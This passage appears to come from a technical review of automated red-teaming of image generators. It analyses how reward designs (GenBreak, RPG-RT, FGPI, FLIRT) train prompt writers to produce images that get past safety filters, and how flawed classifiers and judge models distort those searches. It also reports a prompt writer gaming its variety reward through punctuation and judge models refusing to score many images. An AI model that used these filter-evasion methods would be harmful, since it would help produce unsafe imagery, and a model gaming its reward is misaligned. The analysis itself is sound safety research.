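The variance is across families, weighted by their shares. The formula doesn't include true harm, so the curve rises whether the search finds real failures or false positives. Papers often present such a curve as evidence that a method works.

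Real training is more complicated than the example, but each method has a counterpart in it. *ART* filters its examples once, which corresponds to a single round and would raise B's share from 1% to 7.5%. Its models then imitate a mixture that contains some errors, but no further rounds increase their share. RPG-RT goes through ten rounds, and its preference labels favor B more strongly than the rewards do. When the detector flags only one image in a pair with one from A and one from B, the flagged image comes from B about 13 times as often as from A, because $0.40 \times 0.9505$ is nearly 13 times $0.0495 \times 0.60$.

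A would grow instead of B if the generator were easy to provoke and the detector flagged more than 40% of A's images. B's growth also depends on the prompt writer finding it. In the first round, only one image in 250 is a flagged picture from B. RPG-RT generates about 2,850 images per round, so it would produce roughly 11 of them, which is probably enough to start the growth.

The example shows what can happen but not how often. Finding out would require human labels for images from before and after training, which none of the four papers reports. In 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored versions of three of these methods, and few of the reported successes still counted as successes.

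### Harms that earn nothing

False negatives can steer training away from prompts that often produce harmful images. Suppose family C produces harmful images 30% of the time, six times as often as A, but the detector catches only 5% of them. C then earns a reward of 1.5%, less than a third of A's. If A and C start with equal shares, C's share falls to under 3% after three rounds. The true rate of harmful images drops from 17.5% to 5.7%, while the measured rate rises from 3.2% to 4.9%.

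When the classifier misses a harmful image, the search can stop exploring the generator's worst weakness. The log records the image as an ordinary failure, alongside thousands of harmless ones, and reviewers usually look only at the successes. False positives are easier to catch because they are flagged, so a reviewer can open and reject them.

Some of these methods also train the model to avoid prompts that produce unsafe images the detector misses. In RPG-RT, a rewrite that produces a nude image NudeNet misses loses every comparison with a rewrite whose image NudeNet flags, so DPO makes the model less likely to generate the first rewrite. The missed image can also enter the scoring model's training data as an example of a safe image. In FGPI, the model receives feedback that the image complied with the rules and tries to change it.

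NudeNet misses about half of all nudes in some audits. Xie, Xie and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that classifiers can also overlook harmful content when only the harmless parts of an image change. A search that uses such a classifier as its reward would learn to favor some settings over others for reasons unrelated to the harm.

Checking a random sample of unflagged images would reveal the problem, but it is slow. If 2% of unflagged images are harmful, a reviewer who looks at 200 will find about four, which is enough to show that the detector misses some harmful images but too few to estimate the rate well.

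### What a novelty bonus can do

The novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues might solve part of this problem, because it reduces the reward for repetition and so should push a prompt writer away from family B after heavy use. The bonus does produce variety. Against the chatbot Vicuna, it led to around 50,000 different prompts with a toxicity score above 0.9, compared with roughly 500 for the rival methods.

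But the bonus depends only on the text of the prompts, so a new way of fooling the classifier gets the same bonus as a new way of causing harm. The Llama 2 prompts vary in wording and topic, from cats and dogs to cooks and college football, yet the classifier seems to make the same mistake on most of the printed replies, treating a polite correction as an insult.

The two-family example can be extended to show when a bonus helps. Suppose each family earns its usual reward plus $\lambda(1 - p_k)$, so that the bonus shrinks as the family's share grows. The shares settle where all surviving families earn the same total. With $\lambda = 1$ and only A and B, that happens when

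$$0.0495 + (1 - p_A) = 0.40 + p_A$$

which gives A a share of 32%. Without the bonus, A would have all but disappeared, so the bonus clearly helps. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.35, however, it is too weak to save A.

The result also depends on how many kinds of false positive exist. With two harmless families that the detector flags 40% of the time, A's share falls to 10%. With three, it falls to zero, and the bonus only spreads the search evenly over the three kinds of false positive. The audits found at least three kinds for some detectors.

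A bonus based on the images, or on the kind of harm they show, might work better, but it would still need a classifier that recognises those kinds of harm correctly. Novelty is more useful when people review the results, because they can learn more about a detector from 50 different false positives than from 50 copies of one.

### Where the threshold sits

NudeNet returns scores, so every study that counts successes with it has to choose a threshold. The choices differ a good deal.

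| Study | Role of NudeNet | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Reward and measure | 0.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Preference labels and measure | Not stated |
| Xiang and colleagues | Measure | 0.45 |
| *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* | Measure | 0.8 |

In a measurement, a lower threshold raises the count. In training, the threshold can also change the direction of the search. Suppose that 70% of the harmful images from family A score above 0.45 and 50% score above 0.8. The harmless images from family B mostly get middling scores, with 40% above 0.45 but only 2% above 0.8. Leaving aside A's own false positives, the rewards are:

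| Threshold | Reward for A | Reward for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.5% | 40% | B grows 11 times as fast as A |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 2% | A grows 1.25 times as fast as B |

With a lower detector threshold, the search ends up producing harmless pictures, while with a higher one it slowly moves towards real failures. Two papers could therefore use the same generator, prompt writer and detector but, by setting different thresholds, reach opposite conclusions about whether the method works.

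A high threshold also gives the search less to learn from. With 30 rewrites per prompt, as in RPG-RT, the chance that none of A's images is flagged is 34% at the lower threshold and 47% at the higher one. A prompt with no flagged images provides no pairs of flagged and unflagged images. For the extreme case in which no prompt produces a flagged image, Cao and colleagues suggest starting from hand-made pairs, though they never needed to in their experiments.

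Reported success rates also depend on the number of images generated per prompt. In one reported test of a rival method against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its safety checker, NudeNet flagged 15% of the images. The same method's success rate was 89% when a prompt counted as successful if any of its 30 images was flagged.

Raising the threshold works best on errors that the search hasn't yet exploited. The harmless pictures in the example score in the middle of the range because nothing has pushed their scores higher. When the raw score is the reward, as in Hong and colleagues' work, training favours whichever errors score highest. They report their results at many thresholds, but the reply about cats scored 0.987, so it would count as toxic at nearly all of them.

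## Combining detectors and rewarding filter evasion, 2025

A prompt writer trained on one detector's raw scores drifts towards whatever that detector overrates most. *GenBreak* (2025), a red-teaming system for image generators, explicitly tries to prevent this by averaging the scores of several safety classifiers, so a prompt has to fool more than one of them to score well. A second reward, for harmful images that also get past a filter, partly reintroduces the problem.

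The prompt writer is Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The developers first fine-tuned it on example prompts, then trained it by reinforcement learning against Stable Diffusion 2.1 or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with separate training runs for nudity, violence and hate. The filter in these runs consists of two text classifiers, which check the prompt, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which checks the image.

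### The averaged reward

For an image $y$ and a harm category $c$, the harm reward is

$$R_{\text{harm}}(y) = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{k \in S_c} M_k(y)$$

where $S_c$ is the set of classifiers that cover the category and $M_k(y)$ is classifier $k$'s score, between 0 and 1. For nudity, the set contains NudeNet, the multi-headed classifier and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to check images against a written safety policy. Violence and hate have only the last two, because NudeNet detects nothing but nudity.

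LlavaGuard's score is always 0 or 1. The multi-headed classifier's score is the probability from its head for the category in question. NudeNet's score is its highest confidence among four labels: exposed female breasts, anus, female genitalia, and male genitalia.

These invented scores show what averaging does to different errors:

| Picture | NudeNet | LlavaGuard | Multi-headed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
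| Photographic nude | 0.85 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Suit of armour | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Clothed woman posing | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Painted nude | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Only NudeNet misclassifies the armour. With NudeNet alone as the reward, the armour would score almost as high as the real nude, but averaging the classifiers' scores puts it far below. Averaging does not correct the error on the clothed woman, because two classifiers make it. Her picture passes the 0.5 threshold and scores slightly higher than the painted nude, which NudeNet misses.

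Mehrabi and colleagues had already summed two detectors' scores in *FLIRT*, which ranks images the same way as averaging them. But they counted an image as a success if either score was above 0.5, whereas *GenBreak* requires the average to exceed that threshold. *GenBreak*'s rule produces fewer false positives but can miss harms that only one classifier detects.

### How much dilution survives training

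The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weakens the protection in one situation. The prompt writer produces a group of eight prompts from the same starting example, and the method compares their rewards. In the usual form of GRPO, prompt $i$ becomes more or less likely in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ stands for the eight rewards. If seven prompts earn nothing and the eighth produces the suit of armour, the eighth gets $A = \sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. It would get the same value with a reward of 0.80 as with 0.28, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the dilution.

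This changes when the group contains a real success. With one photographic nude, one suit of armour and six failures, the armour prompt gets 1.66 if NudeNet is the only classifier and 0.44 if the reward is the average. Averaging therefore helps most when it is easy to get unsafe images from the target generator. When the generator is well protected, most groups contain no real success, and a false positive can still score highest of the eight prompts even though averaging lowers its reward.

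This calculation leaves out the other terms in *GenBreak*'s reward, mainly for variety and readable text. These terms also differ from prompt to prompt, so a harm reward of 0.28 has less influence relative to them than one of 0.80 would. The harm reward is therefore still diluted, but less than the average suggests.

The developers did find exploitation of those other reward terms. After long training, the prompt writer began to misuse punctuation, which raised its score for variety. The reward already included a classifier meant to penalise gibberish, but it did not detect this kind, so the developers added fixed rules about punctuation. Anyone reading the prompts could notice this problem, but prompts that exploited the image classifiers might have looked normal.

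### When the average has two members

For violence and hate, the average is $(L + m)/2$, where $L$ is LlavaGuard's score, either 0 or 1, and $m$ is the multi-headed classifier's score. The average exceeds 0.5 only if $L$ is 1, and then any $m$ above zero is enough. At the 0.5 threshold used for the reported success rates, LlavaGuard's score alone therefore determines whether an image counts as a success.

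A picture of a rugby tackle that LlavaGuard wrongly flags would count as violent even if the multi-headed classifier scored it only 0.1. A false alarm from the multi-headed classifier alone could never count as a success, though it could still receive a reward of nearly 0.5 during training. The multi-headed classifier makes the training signal smoother, but it provides no check on LlavaGuard in the final count.

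The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the classifiers agreed. Papernotes' *GenBreak*, a web summary of the version presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, gives these results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Success means the prompt and image passed the filter and the harm score was above 0.5. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Category | Success | Average harm score | What the scores imply |
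|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 60.8% | 0.805 | Each classifier averaged at least 0.415 |
| Violence | 89.7% | 0.875 | Each classifier averaged at least 0.75 |
| Hate | 84.6% | 0.542 | The multi-headed classifier averaged at most 0.24 |

For nudity, the three classifiers' average scores must add up to 2.415. Even if the other two gave every image a perfect score of 1, NudeNet's average would be 0.415, so it must have found one of its four body parts in at least 41.5% of the images. The audit by Liu and colleagues suggests that NudeNet rarely raises false alarms on ordinary generated images, so this is good evidence that the prompts produced a lot of real nudity.

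The figures for hate are much less reassuring. LlavaGuard must have flagged at least 84.6% of the images, because they could not have counted otherwise. The two averages add to 1.084, which leaves at most 0.24 for the multi-headed classifier, so it apparently classified most of these images as harmless. Either the search found hateful images that the multi-headed classifier misses, which is plausible for a detector trained on 480 images, or it found harmless ones that LlavaGuard flags. Averaging the two scores hides this disagreement, and only human review of the images could resolve it.

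The disagreement was specific to that generator. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average harm score for hate was 0.938, so both classifiers must have averaged at least 0.876.

### A bonus for passing the filter

*GenBreak*'s second reward is the harm score again, but a prompt earns it only if neither the prompt nor the image triggers the filter. Let $I$ be 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. The second reward is then $I \cdot R_{\text{harm}}(y)$. The developers gave it a weight of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the plain harm reward, so together the two terms are worth

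$$(1 + 0.6\,I)\,R_{\text{harm}}(y)$$

An image with a harm score of 0.9 earns 0.9 if the filter blocks it and 1.44 if it passes.

Multiplying by the harm score is sensible because a flat bonus for passing the filter would also reward harmless prompts, such as a request for a bowl of fruit. But the product is high only when the scorer rates an image as harmful and the filter lets it through. This disagreement occurs when the filter misses a real harm, which red teaming is meant to find, and also when the scorer wrongly flags a harmless image that the filter correctly passes.

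The balance between the two can be surprisingly bad. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 30% are harmful. The scorer has a recall of 80% and the filter has a recall of 90%. Both have a false positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent.

| | Images | Flagged by scorer | Flagged by scorer and passed by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3,000 | 2,400 | 240 |
| Harmless | 7,000 | 700 | 630 |
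| Scorer's precision | | 77% | 28% |

The scorer is equally accurate in both columns. Its precision falls from 77% to 28% because the filter removes nine in ten of the real harms but only one in ten of the false alarms. If $R_f$ is the filter's recall and $F_f$ its false positive rate, the ratio of real harms to false alarms changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - R_f}{1 - F_f}$$

which is one ninth here. A better filter makes the scorer's precision worse. If the filter catches only half of all harmful images, precision is still 66%, but if it catches 99%, precision falls below 4%.

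### What the bonus does to the search

The 28% applies directly to *GenBreak*'s success rate, which counts only images that pass the filter. It also applies to the fine-tuning examples collected before reinforcement learning. To collect them, the developers had another language model make 20 attempts from each starting prompt, gave each attempt its harm score if it passed the filter and 0 if it did not, and kept the top 20%. They may therefore have trained the prompt writer on a fair number of false alarms before reinforcement learning began.

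During reinforcement learning, blocked images still earn the plain harm reward, which reduces the effect. The table shows by how much, using a hypothetical group of prompts that produce only harmless images, which the scorer often flags by mistake. It lists how often the scorer must flag these images before their prompts earn more than prompts for ordinary harmful images, assuming the error rates above and a score of 1 for every flag.

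| Reward | Average reward for a harmful image | False alarm rate needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score alone | 0.80 | 80% |
| Harm score plus 0.6 bonus | 0.85 | 55% |
| Harm score only if the filter passes the image | 0.08 | 9% |

In the last row, even the average harmless image, with a false alarm rate of 10%, earns a slightly higher reward than the average harmful one. The weights in *GenBreak* avoid this, but lower the bar from 80% to 55%.

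The reward works as intended if the filter has a consistent blind spot. Prompts for harmful images that the filter always passes would earn 1.28 on average, and the harmless group would earn more only if the scorer flagged at least 83% of it. The outcome depends largely on whether the prompt writer first finds a blind spot in the filter or a false alarm in the scorer.

### When scorer and filter both rely on CLIP

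The calculation assumes that the scorer and the filter make independent errors. This is reasonable for the two text classifiers, which never see the image, but less so for the safety checker. The safety checker and the multi-headed classifier both rely on CLIP, so they may share false alarms and misses.

It helps if the filter and the scorer share false alarms, because the filter then blocks many of the harmless pictures that the scorer would wrongly flag. Shared misses hurt, because the harms that get past the filter tend to be ones the scorer also misses. In the next table, each classifier keeps the overall error rates from the example above. With shared false alarms, the filter blocks half of the scorer's false alarms instead of a tenth. With shared misses, it passes only 2% of the harms that the scorer recognises, instead of 10%.

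| Errors in common | Real harms that count | False alarms that count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 240 | 630 | 28% |
| False alarms | 240 | 350 | 41% |
| Misses | 48 | 630 | 7% |
| Both | 48 | 350 | 12% |

A shared backbone can raise or lower precision, so it doesn't always make the result less reliable. However, shared misses always reduce the harm reward the search receives. The filter passes 300 harmful images in every row, but when misses are shared, the scorer recognises only 48 of them and the search receives no harm reward for the other 252.

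For *GenBreak*, this matters mainly for nudity. The safety checker blocks only sexual content, so for violence and hate, passing the filter depends mostly on the wording of the prompt. That may be one reason the success rate was higher for violence and hate than for nudity. For the same reason, the image check removes few of the real harms in those two categories, so precision should fall less than in the example. For nudity, two of the three scorers don't share the safety checker's CLIP embeddings, which limits their overlap with it.

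### Testing the averaged reward

*GenBreak*'s ablation removes parts of the reward, such as the bonus for passing the filter or the terms for variety, to see what each contributes. Papernotes reports that without the bonus, the prompts mostly failed to get past the defences, and that without the variety terms, the prompt writer settled early on a narrow set of prompts. The ablation never removes a classifier from the average, so it doesn't test whether three classifiers resist exploitation better than one, which was the reason for combining them.

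Testing this would require two training runs, one rewarded by NudeNet alone and one by the average, with people labelling a sample of images from each. A test requiring less work would leave LlavaGuard out of the reward and use it only to measure success, although it also misclassifies some images.

According to Papernotes, people's ratings of images had a correlation of 0.71 with the averaged score, so the score probably has a fair amount to do with harm. This is weaker evidence about the images that the search reports as successes. The imaginary scorer above, with its 80% recall and 10% false positive rate, has a correlation of 0.69 with the truth across all 10,000 images, but its precision was 77% before filtering and 28% afterwards. Since a correlation of about 0.7 is compatible with either precision, the useful check would be to have people label only the images that passed the filter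 with a high score.

The 2026 version of *GenBreak* adds a test with a judge not used in training, xAI's Grok 4 Fast. It scored nudity in images from two commercial services, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, and *GenBreak*'s prompts outperformed those of rival methods. This is a better measure of success than the reward itself.

However, the judge's instructions are looser than the reward. They assign scores of 0.4 to 0.6 to images that are noticeably suggestive but don't expose genitals or female breasts, so an image can score 0.6 and exceed the 0.5 threshold without showing any of the body parts NudeNet looks for. A threshold of 0.7 would fit the word "nudity" much better.

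### An ensemble that flagged too much

FGPI, a different system, provides direct evidence of how combined detectors perform in red teaming. In it, Xu and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if any of five detectors flagged it. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt this ensemble and tested it on 433 DALL·E 3 images in four non-sexual categories. Three people labelled each image. The false positive rates below are approximate and are calculated from the other figures.

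| Category | Truly harmful | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25% | 28% | 52% | 45% |
| Self-injury | 17% | 21% | 68% | 53% |
| Suicide | 21% | 28% | 42% | 29% |
| Graphic violence | 19% | 24% | 96% | 72% |

The ensemble's precision was only three to seven percentage points above the share of images that were truly harmful, which is the precision that random flagging would give. For graphic violence, it caught 24 of the 25 harmful images but also flagged about 76 of the 105 others. A prompt writer guided by these labels would learn mostly from images that people did not consider clear violations.

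All these images had already passed DALL·E 3's own filters, as in the filter calculation. The ensemble's precision is close to the 28% in that calculation only by coincidence. It flagged about half of the harmless images, five times the rate assumed there, so its low precision is due more to its own errors than to the filters.

An image counted as harmful only if annotators labeled it an explicit violation, so any borderline image the ensemble flags is a false positive. Counting borderline images as harmful would raise the ensemble's precision, though probably not enough to make it a good reward for graphic violence. The annotators also disagreed considerably, especially about hate, where their Fleiss' kappa was 0.24.

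The reconstruction may also differ from the original, because Xu and colleagues had released no code. Its overall recall of 66% suggests that it does, because Q16, one of its five detectors, reached 72% when tested alone. An ensemble that flags whatever any member flags can't have a lower recall than one of its members, so this one must have used another version of Q16, a different threshold or a different rule for combining the results.

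Either way, combining the detectors did no better than Q16 alone. Both had an overall precision of 24% and an F1 of 0.35. When Kharlapenko and colleagues separately tested the Stable Diffusion safety checker, another of the five detectors, it caught none of the 88 harmful images, which is expected because it filters for sexual content.

They also tested the detectors from *ART*, one of which flagged all or nearly all of the 433 images. If an ensemble counted an image as a success whenever any detector flagged it, adding this detector would make every image a success. If the ensemble averaged the detectors' scores instead, this detector would add the same amount to nearly every score and leave the ranking almost unchanged, but more harmless images would cross a fixed threshold.

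## Vision-language models as judges, 2024–2026

A vision-language model used as a judge, whether a general one such as Gemini or a smaller one trained for moderation, classifies images using a written definition of harm. Researchers can change that definition by editing the text instead of collecting and labelling new images. Each detector has a fixed definition of harm, so combining detectors doesn't make the target of a search more precise.

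### From written criteria to a reward

Kharlapenko and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge. They give it an image and written criteria for one kind of harm, and tell it to be strict. The criteria define a violation, describe borderline cases and give a rough score for each. Gemini returns a score from 0 to 1 with a brief reason, and an image counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.7.

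Hypothetical criteria for graphic violence might assign 0.9 to an open wound, 0.5 to blood without a visible injury, and 0 to a red stain that could be paint. NudeNet could score the picture of the wounded man only for his bare belly. A vision-language model using these criteria would give it 0.9 if the wound is visible, with a reason such as "open wound on the abdomen".

Middle scores help the search when nearly every prompt fails, because the prompt writer can use a reward of 0.5 for a near miss to identify which failures came closest. But the search can also collect partial credit for a long time without ever producing a violation.

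The judge's written reason helps a person checking the results see whether the judge misread the picture or applied a bad rule. It is weaker evidence of how the judge reached its score, because the output format that Kharlapenko and colleagues request puts the score before the reason. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, the reason cannot influence the score.

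A judge's scores also tend to be coarser than a detector's. NudeNet computes a confidence that can take almost any value between 0 and 1, whereas a judge writes its score as text, and language models tend to produce a few round numbers. Many images may therefore share the same score, so a small change in the threshold can reclassify many of them at once.

### GPT-4V and the wording of the question

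Qu and colleagues included GPT-4V, an early general-purpose judge, in their 2024 audit. GPT-4V is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. They tested it with three prompts. The first asked the model to classify the image as safe or unsafe. The second added a definition of the harm in question, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition and follow the one supplied. GPT-4V often replied in whole sentences, so a small language model sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

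GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third. Flagging every image would have scored about 0.57, so the first prompt, a bare question, did little better. Two smaller open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, reached only 0.55 and 0.56, even with their answers to all three prompts combined.

GPT-4V did worst on hateful images. It wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in that category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Together with the published F1 scores, these rates imply that about 16% of the images in the category were hateful. At that proportion, about 28% of GPT-4V's flags were correct, compared with 44% of Q16's. If a search for hateful images had used Q16, the older and much smaller model, a smaller share of its rewards would have gone to harmless images. Both models also missed the same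 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

For the final results, Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over the three prompts, which scored 0.71, no better than the third prompt alone. OpenAI similarly uses a consensus of ten judgements to grade ChatGPT Images 2.0, but its grader runs at high reasoning effort, so it reasons at length before answering.

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking a vote reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. Suppose a judge flags a harmless picture 20% of the time. If the rule requires at least six flags from ten independent judgements, the vote will flag that picture less than 1% of the time. If the judge flags the picture 80% of the time, the vote will flag it about 97% of the time. A search tends to find pictures of the second kind, and voting makes it more likely to be rewarded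 for them.

Cost and speed help explain why researchers kept using detectors such as NudeNet. Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. RPG-RT generates up to 28,500 images in ten rounds, so using GPT-4V as its judge could have cost around $570 and taken almost a day for each target generator. NudeNet is free and takes a fraction of a second per image.

Later general-purpose models also miss harmful images. Xie and colleagues report that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in a large synthetic set.

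### Models trained for moderation

A cheaper option is to train a small vision-language model to apply safety policies. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) did this in *LlavaGuard* with two open models, of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The model receives an image and a policy with nine categories of harm, each listing what images should not show and what they can. It returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category and a written rationale. Because it doesn't return a graded score, *GenBreak* could use only 0 or 1.

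LlavaGuard's training set began with SMID, the photographs used to train Q16. Helff and colleagues filled gaps, such as sexual content, self-harm and animal cruelty, with pictures from web searches until every category had at least 100 images. People labelled the images, and a language model wrote the rationales. Because LlavaGuard and Q16 share some training photographs, they are less independent than their designs suggest.

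To train the model to use the policy, the researchers took unsafe images, rewrote the policy to allow each image's category, and changed the label to safe. They called these cases policy exceptions.

These results are from the researchers' own test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the model passes.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
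|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9% | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (Meta) | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

LlavaGuard had an advantage in its own test because the training and test images came from the same collection and were labelled under the same scheme. On a wider range of images, including generated ones, people agreed with 88% of its ratings. They were apparently reviewing those ratings rather than labelling the images blind, which tends to raise agreement. Images produced by a search are even harder to judge. When Ma and colleagues tested FLUX, LlavaGuard counted far more successes than people confirmed, though the counting rules differed.

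Helff and colleagues also scored how well each model adapts to a new policy, by combining balanced accuracy with the share of policy exceptions it gets right. The correct answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that calls everything safe gets them all right. Llama Guard 3 Vision called almost everything safe, and its published score implies 100% accuracy on the exceptions, compared with 89% for LlavaGuard and 82% for GPT-4o.

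*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It pairs two policies with the same image, one that allows it and one that blocks it, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that answers at random would score about 25% if only the verdict counts. The test has 2,000 questions about 265 images. Three vision-language models described the facts in each image, and fixed rules turned those facts into a label for each policy. People who answered the same questions blind agreed with the labels about 89% of the time.

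| Model | Type | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Moderation | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Moderation | 36.1% | 4.5% |
| SafeGuard-VL | Moderation | 51.0% | 4.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | Moderation | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | Moderation | 76.9% | 72.1% |

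F1 is a poor guide here. About half the correct answers are "block", so a model that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 67%, above GPT-5.4's, and would get no pairs right. The first four models all score below chance on the pairs, so they mostly gave the same answer under both policies. They had learned a general idea of an unsafe image and largely ignored the policy text.

That is surprising for SafeGuard-VL, because its developers built it to handle changing policies. They trained it first to recognise unsafe content and only then to apply a policy, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). GuardReasoner-VL, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did only a little better. Its training data contained 631,000 reasoning steps, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which extends the approach to video and audio.

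PolicyShiftGuard has an advantage on this test because Song and colleagues trained it on policies of the same form. On policies they held back from training, its F1 was 67.0%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 74.2%, but it got more pairs right (70.4% against 55.9%). Training it to reason first lowered its F1 from 76.9% to 64.6%.

On the *UnsafeBench* images, Song and colleagues measured F1 scores of 64.1% for PolicyShiftGuard, 62.4% for SafeGuard-VL, 47.3% for ShieldGemma 2 and 7.1% for Llama Guard 4. Only the first two beat the roughly 57% that a classifier would score by flagging every image.

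When a search uses its own definition of harm, a strong general model therefore usually works better than an off-the-shelf moderation model, but it is slower. PolicyShiftGuard took 0.16 seconds per image and Gemini 3 Flash took about 6 seconds, although sending many requests at once can offset the delay.

### Calibrating a judge against people

A general model still needs good instructions, and only comparing its scores with human labels can show whether they are good. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote criteria for each category from the policy definition and ran small trial searches on a local test system. When they found false positives, or saw the search reaching high scores without real violations, they rewrote the criteria and tried again. They froze the criteria before the comparisons they report, except for minor adjustments for stronger target generators.

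Trial searches test a reward better than a fixed set of images does, because a search actively looks for gaps in the wording. However, trial searches are short, and a longer search might find gaps they miss.

For calibration, members of the research team labelled about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as harmful. The next table covers nudity in DALL·E 3 images, where people judged 53 of 189 images to be violations. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model that earlier red-teaming studies had used as a judge.

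| Classifier | Violations found, of 53 | False alarms, of 136 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| LAION detector | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Q16 | 30 | 81 | 27% |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calibrated | 37 | 18 | 67% |

Flagging images at random would give a precision of 28%, so Q16 and the LAION detector were useless here. NudeNet was as precise as Gemini, but it would have rewarded only 4 of the 53 real violations. InternVL2 found five more violations than Gemini but also raised 60 more false alarms.

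NudeNet's recall was between 5% and 24% on four well-protected systems: DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. (The paper's text gives the range as 4–8%, which doesn't match its table.) Recall was 55% on Leonardo.ai, an image service with weaker protection, close to the result in the audit by Liu and colleagues. A strong filter probably blocks the most obvious nudes, which were the ones NudeNet could recognise.

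Gemini's precision ranged from 51% to 68% on the four protected systems and reached 87% on Leonardo.ai. Its recall was between 70% and 91% throughout. On the 433 non-sexual DALL·E 3 images that had defeated the rebuilt FGPI ensemble, Gemini found 61 of the 88 violations with about 64 false alarms, while Q16 found 63 with about 200.

The comparison somewhat favours Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues used human labels to help choose its threshold, whereas the other classifiers kept the thresholds from earlier papers. Gemini also had criteria that matched the harm in question. InternVL2 is a vision-language model too, so some of its false alarms may come from vaguer instructions rather than weaker vision. An older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did fairly well in a later test with the new criteria, which suggests that the instructions matter a good deal.

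### Fourteen judges and five thresholds

In that test, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran 14 general models on 582 human-labeled images, 216 of them explicit violations, and tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They calculated each model's precision, recall and F1 only on the images it scored.

| Judge | Scored | Refused or failed | Precision at 0.7 | Recall at 0.7 | Best F1 (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
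| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 582 | 0 | 70% | 84% | 0.77 (0.6–0.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 575 | 7 | 82% | 52% | 0.75 (0.6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 581 | 1 | 82% | 76% | 0.79 (0.6–0.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 579 | 4 | 98% | 30% | 0.67 (0.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 333 | 261 | 100% | 12% | 0.56 (0.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 354 | 242 | 82% | 16% | 0.39 (0.6) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 581 | 1 | 76% | 81% | 0.78 (0.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 581 | 1 | 80% | 67% | 0.73 (0.6–0.7) |
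| Kimi K2.5 | 40 | 571 | 100% | 81% | 0.93 (0.6) |
| Seed 2.0 mini | 429 | 160 | 41% | 92% | 0.57 (0.6–0.7) |
| Seed 2.0 lite | 429 | 160 | 66% | 72% | 0.69 (0.6–0.7) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 582 | 0 | 64% | 81% | 0.71 (0.6–0.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 582 | 0 | 79% | 65% | 0.72 (0.6) |
| Pixtral Large | 579 | 3 | 59% | 86% | 0.71 (0.8) |

(For some judges, the published counts of scored and unscored images don't add up to exactly 582.)

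A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-4.1-mini did far better than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 70% of the violations, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 16% at the same threshold.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of model. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 181 violations with 78 false alarms. At 0.8, it found about 84 violations with 4 false alarms. About 171 of the 582 images, nearly 30%, scored at least 0.7 but less than 0.8. Such clustering is expected when a model writes its scores as round numbers, and it leaves no setting between one that raises many false alarms and one that misses many violations.

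The effect of a threshold also depends on the target generator. At 0.8, Gemini still found 55% of the violations from Leonardo.ai but only 9% of those from DALL·E 3, about the same as NudeNet's recall there. A threshold calibrated on one generator therefore can't simply be reused for another.

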